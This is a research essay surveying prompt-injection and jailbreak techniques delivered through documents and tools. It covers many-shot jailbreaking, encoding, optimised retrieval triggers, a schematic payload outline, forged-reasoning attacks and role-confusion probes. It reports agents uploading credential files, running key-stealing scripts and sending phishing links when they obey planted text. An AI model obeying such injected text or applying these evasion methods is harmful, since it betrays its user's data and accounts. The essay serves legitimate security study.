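In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker shows the model a long series of invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote before the technique became known, but it fits their category of competing objectives because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern. The prompt's length may add some mismatched generalisation if safety training contained few prompts that long.

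A chat message with hundreds of invented exchanges is easy for anyone monitoring the service to notice. The same exchanges look more natural in a document, because support logs, interview transcripts and FAQs are long and full of dialogue. An agent that opens the whole file may read every exchange.

A RAG system may not give the model a whole document, because it retrieves passages, and some embedding models accept only about 500 tokens at a time. A long run of examples would reach the model in pieces, if at all. The attacker could use fewer examples, but the technique depends on having many.

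Damianakis and Psounis classify these runs as fabricated dialogue, a category that also includes text imitating the model's own earlier answers or reasoning. In a document, fabricated dialogue may also confuse the model about who wrote the text, so it can affect whether the model obeys the text as well as whether it refuses.

### Encoding and translation

An attacker can write a request in a code, a cipher or another language. The technique relies on mismatched generalisation, since the model can read the request but may have seen few refusals of requests in that form.

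Encoding is somewhat less useful to an attacker in a document than in a chat. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests when they encoded only the question, 6% when they asked only for an encoded answer, and 34% when they did both. An attacker in a chat can decode the answer. But a user who asked for a summary and gets a block of meaningless characters will suspect a fault or an attack, so an attacker using a document often has to give up the encoded answer and much of the benefit. The attacker can still decode the answer if a tool sends it to them.

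The model also needs a reason to decode the text, which a chat user supplies by asking. An encoded passage in a document is only data until another instruction tells the model to read it and act on it, and that instruction may have to be in plain language. Text in another language is less conspicuous, because foreign-language pages are normal on the web and a user may ask for a translation anyway.

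Encoding in documents can also get an injection past software that checks incoming text. Figures from PIAtlas suggest this is its main use in injections. Obfuscation, the class that includes encoding and translation, appears in 5% of the attack templates from benchmarks, but in 69% of a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant protected by several filters.

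### Machine-optimised strings

These are strings, like the ones in Chaudhari and colleagues' planted passages, that a search program builds to make a chosen model start its answer agreeably. They usually look like nonsense. Both explanations apply, since the strings force an opening that makes refusal unlikely and don't resemble anything in ordinary safety training.

A jailbreak string tuned by a program works best in the setting it was tuned for. In chat, the attacker writes the request around the string, but an attacker who puts it in a document can't predict exactly what else the model will see, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and perhaps several other search results. This doesn't always defeat the attack, since some of Chaudhari and colleagues' passages carried over to other models.

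A nonsensical string is also easy for a person to spot if the attacker leaves it in view.

### Getting the document retrieved

Many experiments avoid the problem of retrieval by telling an assistant to read the latest email, which the researchers have poisoned, or by using a collection that contains little besides the poisoned text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested retrieval itself on 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 ordinary questions for each collection. For every question, the researchers added one document containing a plainly written injection, and that document never appeared among the top five results.

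They then split the injected text into two parts. The *attack fragment* carries the attacker's instructions. The *trigger fragment*, a short sequence of tokens in front of it, is there only to get the document retrieved. For an expected question q and an attack fragment D, the attacker looks for the trigger x that maximises

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ∥ D))

where E(q) is the embedding of q, ∥ joins two pieces of text, and sim is again the similarity of two embeddings. The search program starts with random sequences, scores them, keeps the best and draws new ones that resemble them. It needs only the ability to send text to the embedding model, which companies such as OpenAI sell as a service. Chaudhari and colleagues needed access to the retriever's internals for the equivalent step. At OpenAI's prices, finding a trigger cost about $0.21 per question.

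With triggers of five to ten tokens, the document reached the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, it needed about 15 tokens to reach the top five for at least 80% of questions. Large collections were no safer than small ones. The attack was harder when the collection already had several documents that closely matched the question, because the planted one had to outrank them.

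The split is useful for injected jailbreaks because the jailbreak instructions can make a document harder to retrieve. Instructions to adopt a persona, for example, have nothing to do with a question about travel expenses, so they make the document look less relevant. A trigger can compensate for this almost regardless of what the instructions are. When Chang and colleagues added a trigger to attack fragments they had not optimised it for, it still made those texts much more similar to the question.

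The attacker has to guess roughly what users will ask, although rewording the question usually lowered retrieval by less than ten points. They also need to know fairly well which embedding model the system uses. A trigger built with one small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues did not test two common designs: systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, and systems that use a second model to reorder the results.

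An agent that retrieves a malicious instruction does not always follow it. In one experiment, a planted email told an assistant to run a script that would steal the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. A single agent built on GPT-4o retrieved the email every time but ran the script in only 2% to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is less likely to act on text that looks openly harmful. In another attack, which used only ordinary email actions, the same agent sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of trials.

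When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the script ran in 72% of trials, or 80% if the email also repeated the user's question. This is probably because the agent running the code received it from another agent and never saw the email. The attack got around the model's caution by splitting the task, without persona wording or any other obvious jailbreak. These rates are rough estimates because they come from ten questions about one person's mailbox, each run five times.

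### One attempt, many readers

Jailbreaking a chatbot usually takes trial and error. Yu and colleagues built a program that revised failed jailbreaks, tested each revision on the target model and tried again. It started with 766 failed prompts and got 729 of them to work.

An attacker who plants a document usually gets no such feedback, and may never learn that a model summarised the page or refused the request. They may not know which model will read the page, and the choice of technique depends heavily on it. The role-play prompt that worked on GPT-4 in 75% of cases never worked on Claude v1.3. The combined attack worked on both but failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow such complicated instructions. Attackers can practise on their own copy of a product, but they can't reproduce the victim's question, files and stored memory, and the vendor may update the model in the meantime.

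Even with feedback, most attempts fail. According to Damianakis and Psounis, only about 2% of the distinct entries in two public competitions, one of them LLMail-Inject, succeeded.

What the attacker loses in attempts they may regain in readers. Suppose that a page succeeds against 2% of the assistants that read it. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one success among 100 readers would be

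1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Many people use the same few models, so a page that fails against one user's assistant will probably fail against the next user's too. But a page that works against a popular product could affect a large share of the people who open it in that product.

Unsuspecting users also help the attacker by continuing the conversation, since their messages give the persona the model has adopted more chances to act, as the journalist's did in the Bing Chat test. An agent also has its user's access, so the attacker can reach files and accounts that they couldn't reach by jailbreaking their own chatbot.

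A person may also read the document, before or after the model does. McHugh describes an innocent-looking carrier that has to get the text retrieved, satisfy a human reviewer, use up that reviewer's attention, and lead the model to expect ordinary content. He treats concealment separately. If a résumé contains white text on a white background, the résumé is the carrier and the colour is the concealment.

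Attackers have more need to hide injected instructions that contain jailbreak wording. A request to forward a file can pass for a routine step in a business email, but a speech about an AI with no rules can't. Hidden instructions are strong evidence of an attack once somebody finds them, though this is less of a concern for the attacker when an agent opens web pages by itself and nobody looks at the source.

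### How often injections use personas

PIAtlas gives a rough idea of which techniques people use in injections. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject. The first author independently labelled 300 templates and got very similar results. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What it includes | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
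|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Plain commands, orders to ignore earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Forged role labels, dialogues and tool results | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | Claims of authority, urgency or an authorised test | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Personas, unrestricted modes, fiction | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Prescribed openings, refusal suppression | 8% | 12% |
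| Obfuscation | Encoding, translation, optimised strings | 5% | 69% |

Persona and unrestricted-AI claims fall under scenario framing, whose 14% share of templates overstates how widespread they are. One benchmark, BrowseSafe, accounts for about 550 of the roughly 630 templates in that class. Without it, the share would be about 2%. AgentDojo and three other benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate agent defences contain no scenario framing, so their scores don't measure how well a defence handles injected personas.

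Personas may still work despite the low figures. Damianakis and Psounis left out datasets devoted to jailbreaks, so their collection was bound to contain fewer personas. The attackers in LLMail-Inject could use personas but mostly chose other methods. Attackers may use jailbreak wording only where they need it, and these attackers were asking an email assistant to send an email, which is a permitted task. Alternatively, the competition's filters may have caught personas easily. Scenario framing also appears in two of the 13 real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, but that sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

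### A schematic payload

The outline below combines Chang and colleagues' split with McHugh's components, and it omits all attack wording. Real attacks often merge or leave out parts. For example, a false report that an unrestricted assistant has taken over can serve as both the break and the jailbreak.

| Part of the payload | Function | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Matches a question that users are likely to ask | Retrieval |
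| Cover material | Makes the document look ordinary to people and to the model | Retrieval and human review |
| Break | Suggests that the document has ended and instructions have begun | Obedience |
| Claim of source | Attributes the instructions to someone with authority | Obedience |
| Jailbreak | Discourages the model from refusing | Refusal |
| Request | States the forbidden task | Refusal |
| Output route | Determines where the result goes and what the user sees | Usefulness to the attacker |

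## Why does a model obey text from a source it should not trust?

Developers train agents not to follow instructions in tool results such as web pages, but some agents obey planted instructions anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that these agents mistake the source of the text, rather than recognizing the source and disregarding it. They say a model infers a text's role mainly from how it sounds, so it treats a command on a web page as the user's when the command sounds like something a user would write. They call this role confusion.

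They propose the same mechanism for jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a more trusted source, such as the system prompt or the model's earlier answers. This mechanism does not explain every jailbreak. A request written in a cipher, for example, can get past refusal training while still appearing to come from the user.

Ye and colleagues, following Wang, Jiang and colleagues in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. Suppose a page tells an agent to send a file of passwords to a stranger. With *role perception*, the model recognises the page as a tool result and ignores any command in it, whatever the wording. With *attack memorisation*, the model refuses because requests for password files were a common attack in its training. Memorisation can fail as soon as an attacker finds unfamiliar wording. A model can score well on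 a benchmark of familiar attacks with either one, and Ye and colleagues use this to explain why skilled people can break into models with near-perfect scores.

### Role probes

Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from those numbers. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe that identifies roles, because text labeled as the user's is usually also written like a user's, and the probe could learn the style instead of the label.

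Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the words constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and put every passage under five labels: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. A *role probe* then learned to tell which label a token was under. For a token with activations h, it computes the probability of role r as

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where wᵣ and bᵣ are weights that the probe learns for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability for user text "Userness". They can measure both before the model has written any of its reply.

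They first applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The model was gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. They kept the words of the conversation the same and changed the labels:

| Labels on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User label on everything | 85% |

With the correct labels, the user's words averaged 3% CoTness and the model's answers 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue despite being trained only on web passages. Removing the labels hardly changed its scores, though this should have made them meaningless because the probe had learned to detect only the labels. In the third test, the reasoning carried the user label but averaged only 2% Userness. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning label and a reasoning-like style produce the same internal signal, and that the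 style contributes more to it.

One conversation with one model is a small sample, so the researchers also used 200 conversations and four models. This time they moved messages written by real users under the tool label, as happens when a model reads a web page where an attacker has put a user-like command.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
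| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The label lowers Userness by 3 to 12 points, but if labels alone determined Userness, it would fall to about zero.

For system text, position in the sequence matters more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, early tokens scored as system text on the probe whatever their label. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens into a sequence, the probe gave it a system-text score of only about 5%.

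These scores don't show that the true label has disappeared from the model's activations. The probe's scores for all the roles must add up to 100%, so a strong signal from style leaves a low score for the true label even if the label is still detectable in some other way. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes assume each role corresponds to a direction in the activations, and they add in a companion essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection*, that the method works only for roles that a model separates linearly. Every model they tested separated user text from answers, but fewer separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b was especially good at separating all the roles.

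### Forged reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem and then acts on its conclusions without deriving them again. If it mistook someone else's text for its own reasoning, it would likely act on that too. Ye and colleagues tested this with CoT Forgery, an attack that puts fabricated reasoning in favour of compliance into a user's message or a tool result. They had developed it in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, which they won. In the experiments, they tried each attack only once.

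| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack text | The user | A web page |
| Attacker's goal | Answers to harmful requests | Upload of a file of secrets |
| Success without forged reasoning | 0–4% | 0–2%, but 26% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Success with forged reasoning | Over 80% for both gpt-oss models and o4-mini; 17–52% for the GPT-5 family | 56–70% |

The chat experiment tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The attack's success rate averaged about 60% across the models. The 0–4% figure covers both plain requests, which Ye and colleagues tested themselves, and well-known jailbreaks, for which they took the rates from OpenAI's reports. The comparison with plain requests is therefore more reliable. The attack also worked on three models from other developers, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct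 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

In the agent experiment, a user asked for a summary of a web page and warned the agent about malicious commands in it. The agent could run shell commands and had a file of credentials in its workspace. Ye and colleagues prepared two versions of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version hid a command to upload the file, and the other hid the same command followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning. The reported rates include every attempt to upload the file, successful or not. With 100 pages per version, chance could move each rate by about ten percentage points either way. This could explain much of the spread from 56% to 70%, but not the rise from 2%.

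### Style and argument

The quality of the forged reasoning made little difference to the chat attack's success. To test whether the reasoning worked by persuading the model, Ye and colleagues replaced its plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%.

Ye and colleagues then kept each argument but rewrote it in ordinary prose, without the features typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, the model's real reasoning 68%, and the rewritten forgeries 29%. When they grouped all 626 attempts by CoTness, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%.

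As the edits lowered CoTness from 79% to 20%, the attack's success rate dropped from 61% to 10%, with partial rewrites in between. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but the figures conflict with other results in the paper. Ye and colleagues attribute them to gpt-oss-20b, yet the unedited attack succeeded on that model more than 80% of the time in the main chat experiment. The 61% matches the average for all six models.

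A forgery's CoTness also started low and rose gradually as the model read more of it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the same gradual rise could help explain many-shot jailbreaking, but they did not test this.

### Plain injections

Most injections contain only a command, without forged reasoning. To study such injections, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around the same command to upload a file of secrets. Some labeled the command as coming from the user or a tool, some imitated the formatting of other chat systems, and 30 did not indicate a source. The researchers measured the Userness of the command only, not of the words around it.

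Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all templates but 100% of the top 5% for Userness. Simply stating who was speaking therefore changed how gpt-oss-20b represented the same command. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

Perhaps templates that claim to quote the user are better attacks for some unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues checked by estimating the effects of Userness and of the declared source together:

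log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84D_user − 0.64D_tool

Here p is the probability of success and U is Userness, from 0 to 1. D_user is 1 if the template attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and D_tool works the same way for a tool. A rise of 0.1 in U multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, when the declared source stays the same. Userness therefore helps predict success even after accounting for the source the template declares.

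The 1,000 attempts reused the same templates and only ten web pages, although the standard errors account for the repeated templates. These attempts and the 626 chat attempts all used gpt-oss-20b, so the evidence that role confusion predicts success comes from a single model, which suits the probes unusually well.

### From prediction to cause

Ye and colleagues changed the text of their attacks and found that success changed along with CoTness or Userness. This makes a causal link plausible, but different wording can also affect success in other ways. For example, a rewritten forgery might look more like an attack the model saw in training. A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes the model's activations.

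*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on small open models. It defines role differently, by whether a user's request makes a sentence an instruction to carry out or material to work on. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction if the user asks the model to execute it, and data if the user asks for a summary of it. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Quotation marks could not explain the result, because the role they went with was reversed between training and testing. In simple prompts, these models therefore did represent whether they were supposed to act on a sentence.

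The same signal also separated AgentDojo runs in which an injection had taken over the agent from runs in which the agent had resisted, with an AUROC of 0.835 at one late layer. But when Yu, Xing and colleagues shifted Qwen's activations along the role direction, the attack success rate on one set of office tasks stayed near its baseline of 34.6%. Shifting them along a different direction, derived by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, lowered the rate to 21.2%. In a simpler test, though, swapping the role component between two prompts in the later layers changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. So a signal can predict whether an attack succeeds without being an effective way to control the outcome. Yu, Xing and colleagues define role too differently from Ye and colleagues for this to count as a replication of the latter's study.

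Russinovich (2026) came closer to a replication in *CounterSteer*, which develops a defence that alters activations. He reproduced the link between Userness and attack success on gpt-oss-20b. Across models, however, the direction of the comparison depended on the set of attacks and their wording, and the role signal was causally linked to following injections on one model but not on another. His defence includes a component based on the role probes for gpt-oss-20b but not for Qwen3-30B.

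Russinovich also describes attacks that role confusion explains less well. In one type, the agent calls the tool its user wanted, but with a detail the attacker chose, such as a different recipient. His probes could detect the model's decision only once the model was writing that detail, not from its activations over the planted text. The decision in these cases may depend on what the model does later, not only on how it first represents the page.

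Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each and measured how much the planted text resembled system text, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured its resemblance to user text or reasoning. The score distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it did failed attacks. The AUROCs were 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.802 and 0.757 on Gemma. This is consistent with role confusion, although the difference on Gemma is small. A method that tracks whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction detected successful attacks better in both models.

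Misjudging the source is probably not the only reason models obey injected text. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 agent turns that contained an injection and that a probe had flagged, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action. In an agent transcript from Ye and colleagues, the model at first notes that it may not upload secrets, but forged reasoning on the page it is reading overrides that judgement and it complies. Both examples show that a model can recognise a danger without refusing, though neither rules out role confusion, since a model could call a request risky while still taking it for the user's.

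### Memorised attacks and learned shortcuts

Novelty may explain part of the attack's success, since models had seen plenty of ordinary injections in training and had probably never seen forged reasoning. It can't explain all of it, because the versions rewritten in ordinary prose were just as new, made the same argument and mostly failed.

Memorisation seems to better explain what happened afterwards. In their essay, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, so the success rates in the paper describe models as they were in late 2025. They think the newer models have learned to treat text that resembles their own reasoning as suspicious, without getting better at identifying its source. The evidence for this is limited because role probes need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for closed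 models.

If they are right, the remedy would also make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do, because a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to doubt both. Similarly, a model that learns to distrust every request to upload a credentials file will also refuse some of its user's legitimate requests.

Another possible explanation is that models learn shortcuts in fine-tuning. This is compatible with role confusion, because the shortcuts would explain how the confusion measured by the probes develops. According to Ye and colleagues, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that a model can learn to rely on position or another cue if its training always pairs a role with the same kind of task. The low score for a system prompt placed 100 tokens in fits this finding. Ye and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface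 Heuristics* (2026), which reports that models trained to detect injections rely on shallow cues such as particular words.

Ye and colleagues found that the models they tested often failed to distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, but they treat a cleaner separation of roles as an open research problem. On Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Willison took the paper as confirmation that models cannot make this distinction, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises the paper more cautiously, saying that models learn to recognise the style of each role and not just its label.

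### Forbidden requests in tool results

An injected jailbreak uses a third party's text to get a model to perform a forbidden task, and neither of Ye and colleagues' main experiments clearly meets both conditions. The requests in the chat experiment were forbidden, but they came from the user. In the agent experiment, the instructions came from a web page, but uploading a credentials file is not necessarily forbidden, since a developer might ask a coding agent to back one up. The agent in the printed transcript did classify the upload as off limits, so some of these attacks may have overcome a refusal. Ye and colleagues could have checked by having the user make the same request, but they report no such test.

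The appendices describe further models, rewritten forgeries, activations during both kinds of attack and the full set of template types, but no experiment there puts a StrongREJECT request in a tool result either. The 60% success rate in the abstract comes from the chat experiment, although the abstract mentions user prompts and tool outputs together before giving it, which could suggest that the figure covers both.

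The probe results give some reason to expect that the attack would carry over from chat to tool results. Forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness in tool results and 79% in chat, so gpt-oss-20b seems to have represented it similarly in both places. The evidence is weaker for the accompanying command, which averaged 51% Userness and 33% for the tool role in tool results, so the model's representation of its source was much less clear. The chat results also don't show how often a model would treat a forbidden request on a web page as a request at all.

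*AdversarialCoT* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It describes an attack that imitates a model's reasoning in a single retrieved document, but the attack is meant to mislead the model, not to obtain forbidden content. The study also does not show how much of the effect comes from getting the document retrieved and how much from manipulating the reasoning. A direct test would put the StrongREJECT requests on web pages, with and without forged reasoning, and count refusals separately from cases in which the agent only summarised the page.

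## Do refusals weaken when a model reads documents or uses tools?

In an injected jailbreak, the model encounters a forbidden request while reading a document or using a tool. If models refuse less often in that setting even without an attack, part of the attack's success is due to the setting rather than the attack's wording. Researchers can measure the setting's effect by having the user openly ask for something forbidden while the documents contain no planted instructions. Role confusion cannot explain the results, because the request comes from the user.

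### Harmless documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. The questions came from existing safety tests and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. With retrieval, they used a keyword search to pick the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and instructed the model to answer only from those. They used Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs), to identify unsafe answers.

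Retrieval made most of the models less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. With retrieval, its unsafe answers covered all 16 risk categories, up from seven.

The paragraphs themselves were rarely to blame. An and colleagues classed 94.7% of the retrieved sets as safe, meaning that none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers:

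| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The document labels are imperfect. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, so the safe group may include some unsafe paragraphs. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain the result. For it to account for the whole increase in Llama-3-8B, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be unsafe, assuming they had the same effect as the sets labelled unsafe.

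An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning an article about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it had added material from its own knowledge, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

Gemma-7B appears unaffected by retrieval because it was bad at answering questions from retrieved text. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 5%. A model that can't find the answer in a document will also give fewer harmful answers.

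The study can't show which part of the setting weakened the refusals, because the retrieval condition had a different instruction as well as extra text. A single paragraph changed the results, and more paragraphs generally made the models less safe, but each one added both length and relevant content. All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, and the most resistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed when the documents were safe.

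### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied the parts of the setting separately. They matched 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics. Each page was rated from 1 (opposes the request, as a safety warning does) to 5 (directly provides what the request asks for). Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests under four conditions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

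| Condition | What happens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The user makes the request | 1.80 |
| Pasted page | The prompt includes the text of the page | 2.47 |
| Agent | The user gives the page's address with the request, and the model fetches the page and answers | 2.66 |
| Separate turns | The model fetches the page first, and the user makes the request afterwards | 2.44 |

Pasting in the page accounted for 0.67 points of the 0.86-point rise between the no-page condition and the agent condition, so most of the effect did not require a tool. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% in the agent condition.

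The agent condition scored higher than the separate turns in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to a *commitment bias*, in which a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse the request afterwards. The separate turns might also have helped just by adding a turn to the conversation. To test this, the researchers added a harmless exchange before the normal agent prompt, which produced only about a third of the improvement.

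Even pages that opposed the request weakened refusals. The agents' mean score was 2.25 with those pages, compared with 1.80 with no page and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote one after reading a fire-safety page that explained what to do if a threat arrives but gave no instructions for writing one.

The size of this effect is uncertain. For all four Qwen models, the paper's confidence intervals lie about a third of a point below the differences between its reported averages, and the paper does not explain why. Across all eight models, the mean effect is 0.26 points when calculated from the midpoints of the intervals and 0.45 when calculated from the reported averages. Five of the eight intervals still exclude zero.

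The effect was smaller in most of the commercial models. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini and 0.09 for GPT-4, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nawal and colleagues excluded requests for copyrighted text from these figures because the opposing pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the work the user wanted. On those requests, four of the six commercial models became much safer.

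### Refusals in text and in tool calls

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early result from *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024): a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the result may reflect the new wording as well as the use of a browser. GPT-4o is also several generations old.

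Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models in February 2026, on different tasks. Each model had tools for a regulated field, such as medicine or finance, and a user asked for something that required a forbidden tool call, such as opening patient records. The researchers varied the system prompt and recorded how often the model made no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
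|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

With the safety prompt, the models made a forbidden call and then refused in their text 219 times, or in about 5% of runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 text refusals came with a forbidden call. But the text scoring used only the final message, written after all the tool calls had finished. A model might have opened a record, seen what it contained and then declined to pass it on. That would still be a breach, but the model would have complied first and refused later, rather than doing both at once.

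These results don't show that tools weaken refusals. Every run gave the model tools, with no chat-only condition for comparison, and five of the seven types of request used a jailbreaking technique. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the text. If so, the processes are far from fully separate, since the safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

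The paper also attributes Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools, because Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. That comparison is unfair to a model that refuses by making no calls, because it excludes those successful refusals.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examines an earlier step, the decision to fetch a page. The user gave an address and a harmful request, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page before seeing its content. Seven open models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of 296 harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% when the user asked only for a summary of the same pages. Three commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and at least 93% of summary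 requests. The harmful requests therefore made the models more cautious before any document could affect them.

The researchers divided each of 147 requests into a topic, an action and a detail such as "step by step", then replaced or removed each part in turn to see which mattered. Making the action neutral changed the share of pages opened by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The rewriting also changed how natural and practical the requests sounded, so the action's harmfulness may not account for all 19 points.

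When a model opened a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn about a third of the time. This is a clearer contradiction than the one in *Mind the GAP*, though opening a public page does little harm by itself. After the models opened a page, 74.5% of their answers were harmful on average, but this is weak evidence about the effect of harmless documents because the researchers had chosen the most helpful page available for each request. Models also didn't always refuse when they left a page closed. Mistral-7B opened very few pages, but when it opened none, it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

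### Length, topic and training

There are several possible reasons why documents weaken refusals. A long input may make the harmful request less prominent. Refusal training may consist mostly of short chats and so carry over poorly to other settings, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Or summarising and quoting may look like harmless tasks even when the result is harmful.

The experiments provide the most evidence on dilution, and most of that evidence counts against it. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the agents' mean score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Some of the unrelated pages contained dangerous material, such as instructions for making drugs, but that material did not help with requests about other subjects.

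A model told to answer from an unrelated page might decline because the answer isn't there, as Gemma-7B often did. Another of their tests avoids this problem. Six models fetched Wikipedia's article on bicycles, and the user then made the harmful request without mentioning the page. The mean score was about 1.7, compared with 1.8 for the same models with no page. A tool call and a page of unrelated text therefore did not weaken refusals by themselves, although much longer inputs might.

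Nawal and colleagues also compared pages of equal length, but only with two Qwen models. They measured the probability that the model's first token would be one that often begins a refusal:

| Text the model has read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Page opposing the request | 18% | 30% |
| The same page with neutral words in place of the harmful topic | 65% | 81% |
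| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

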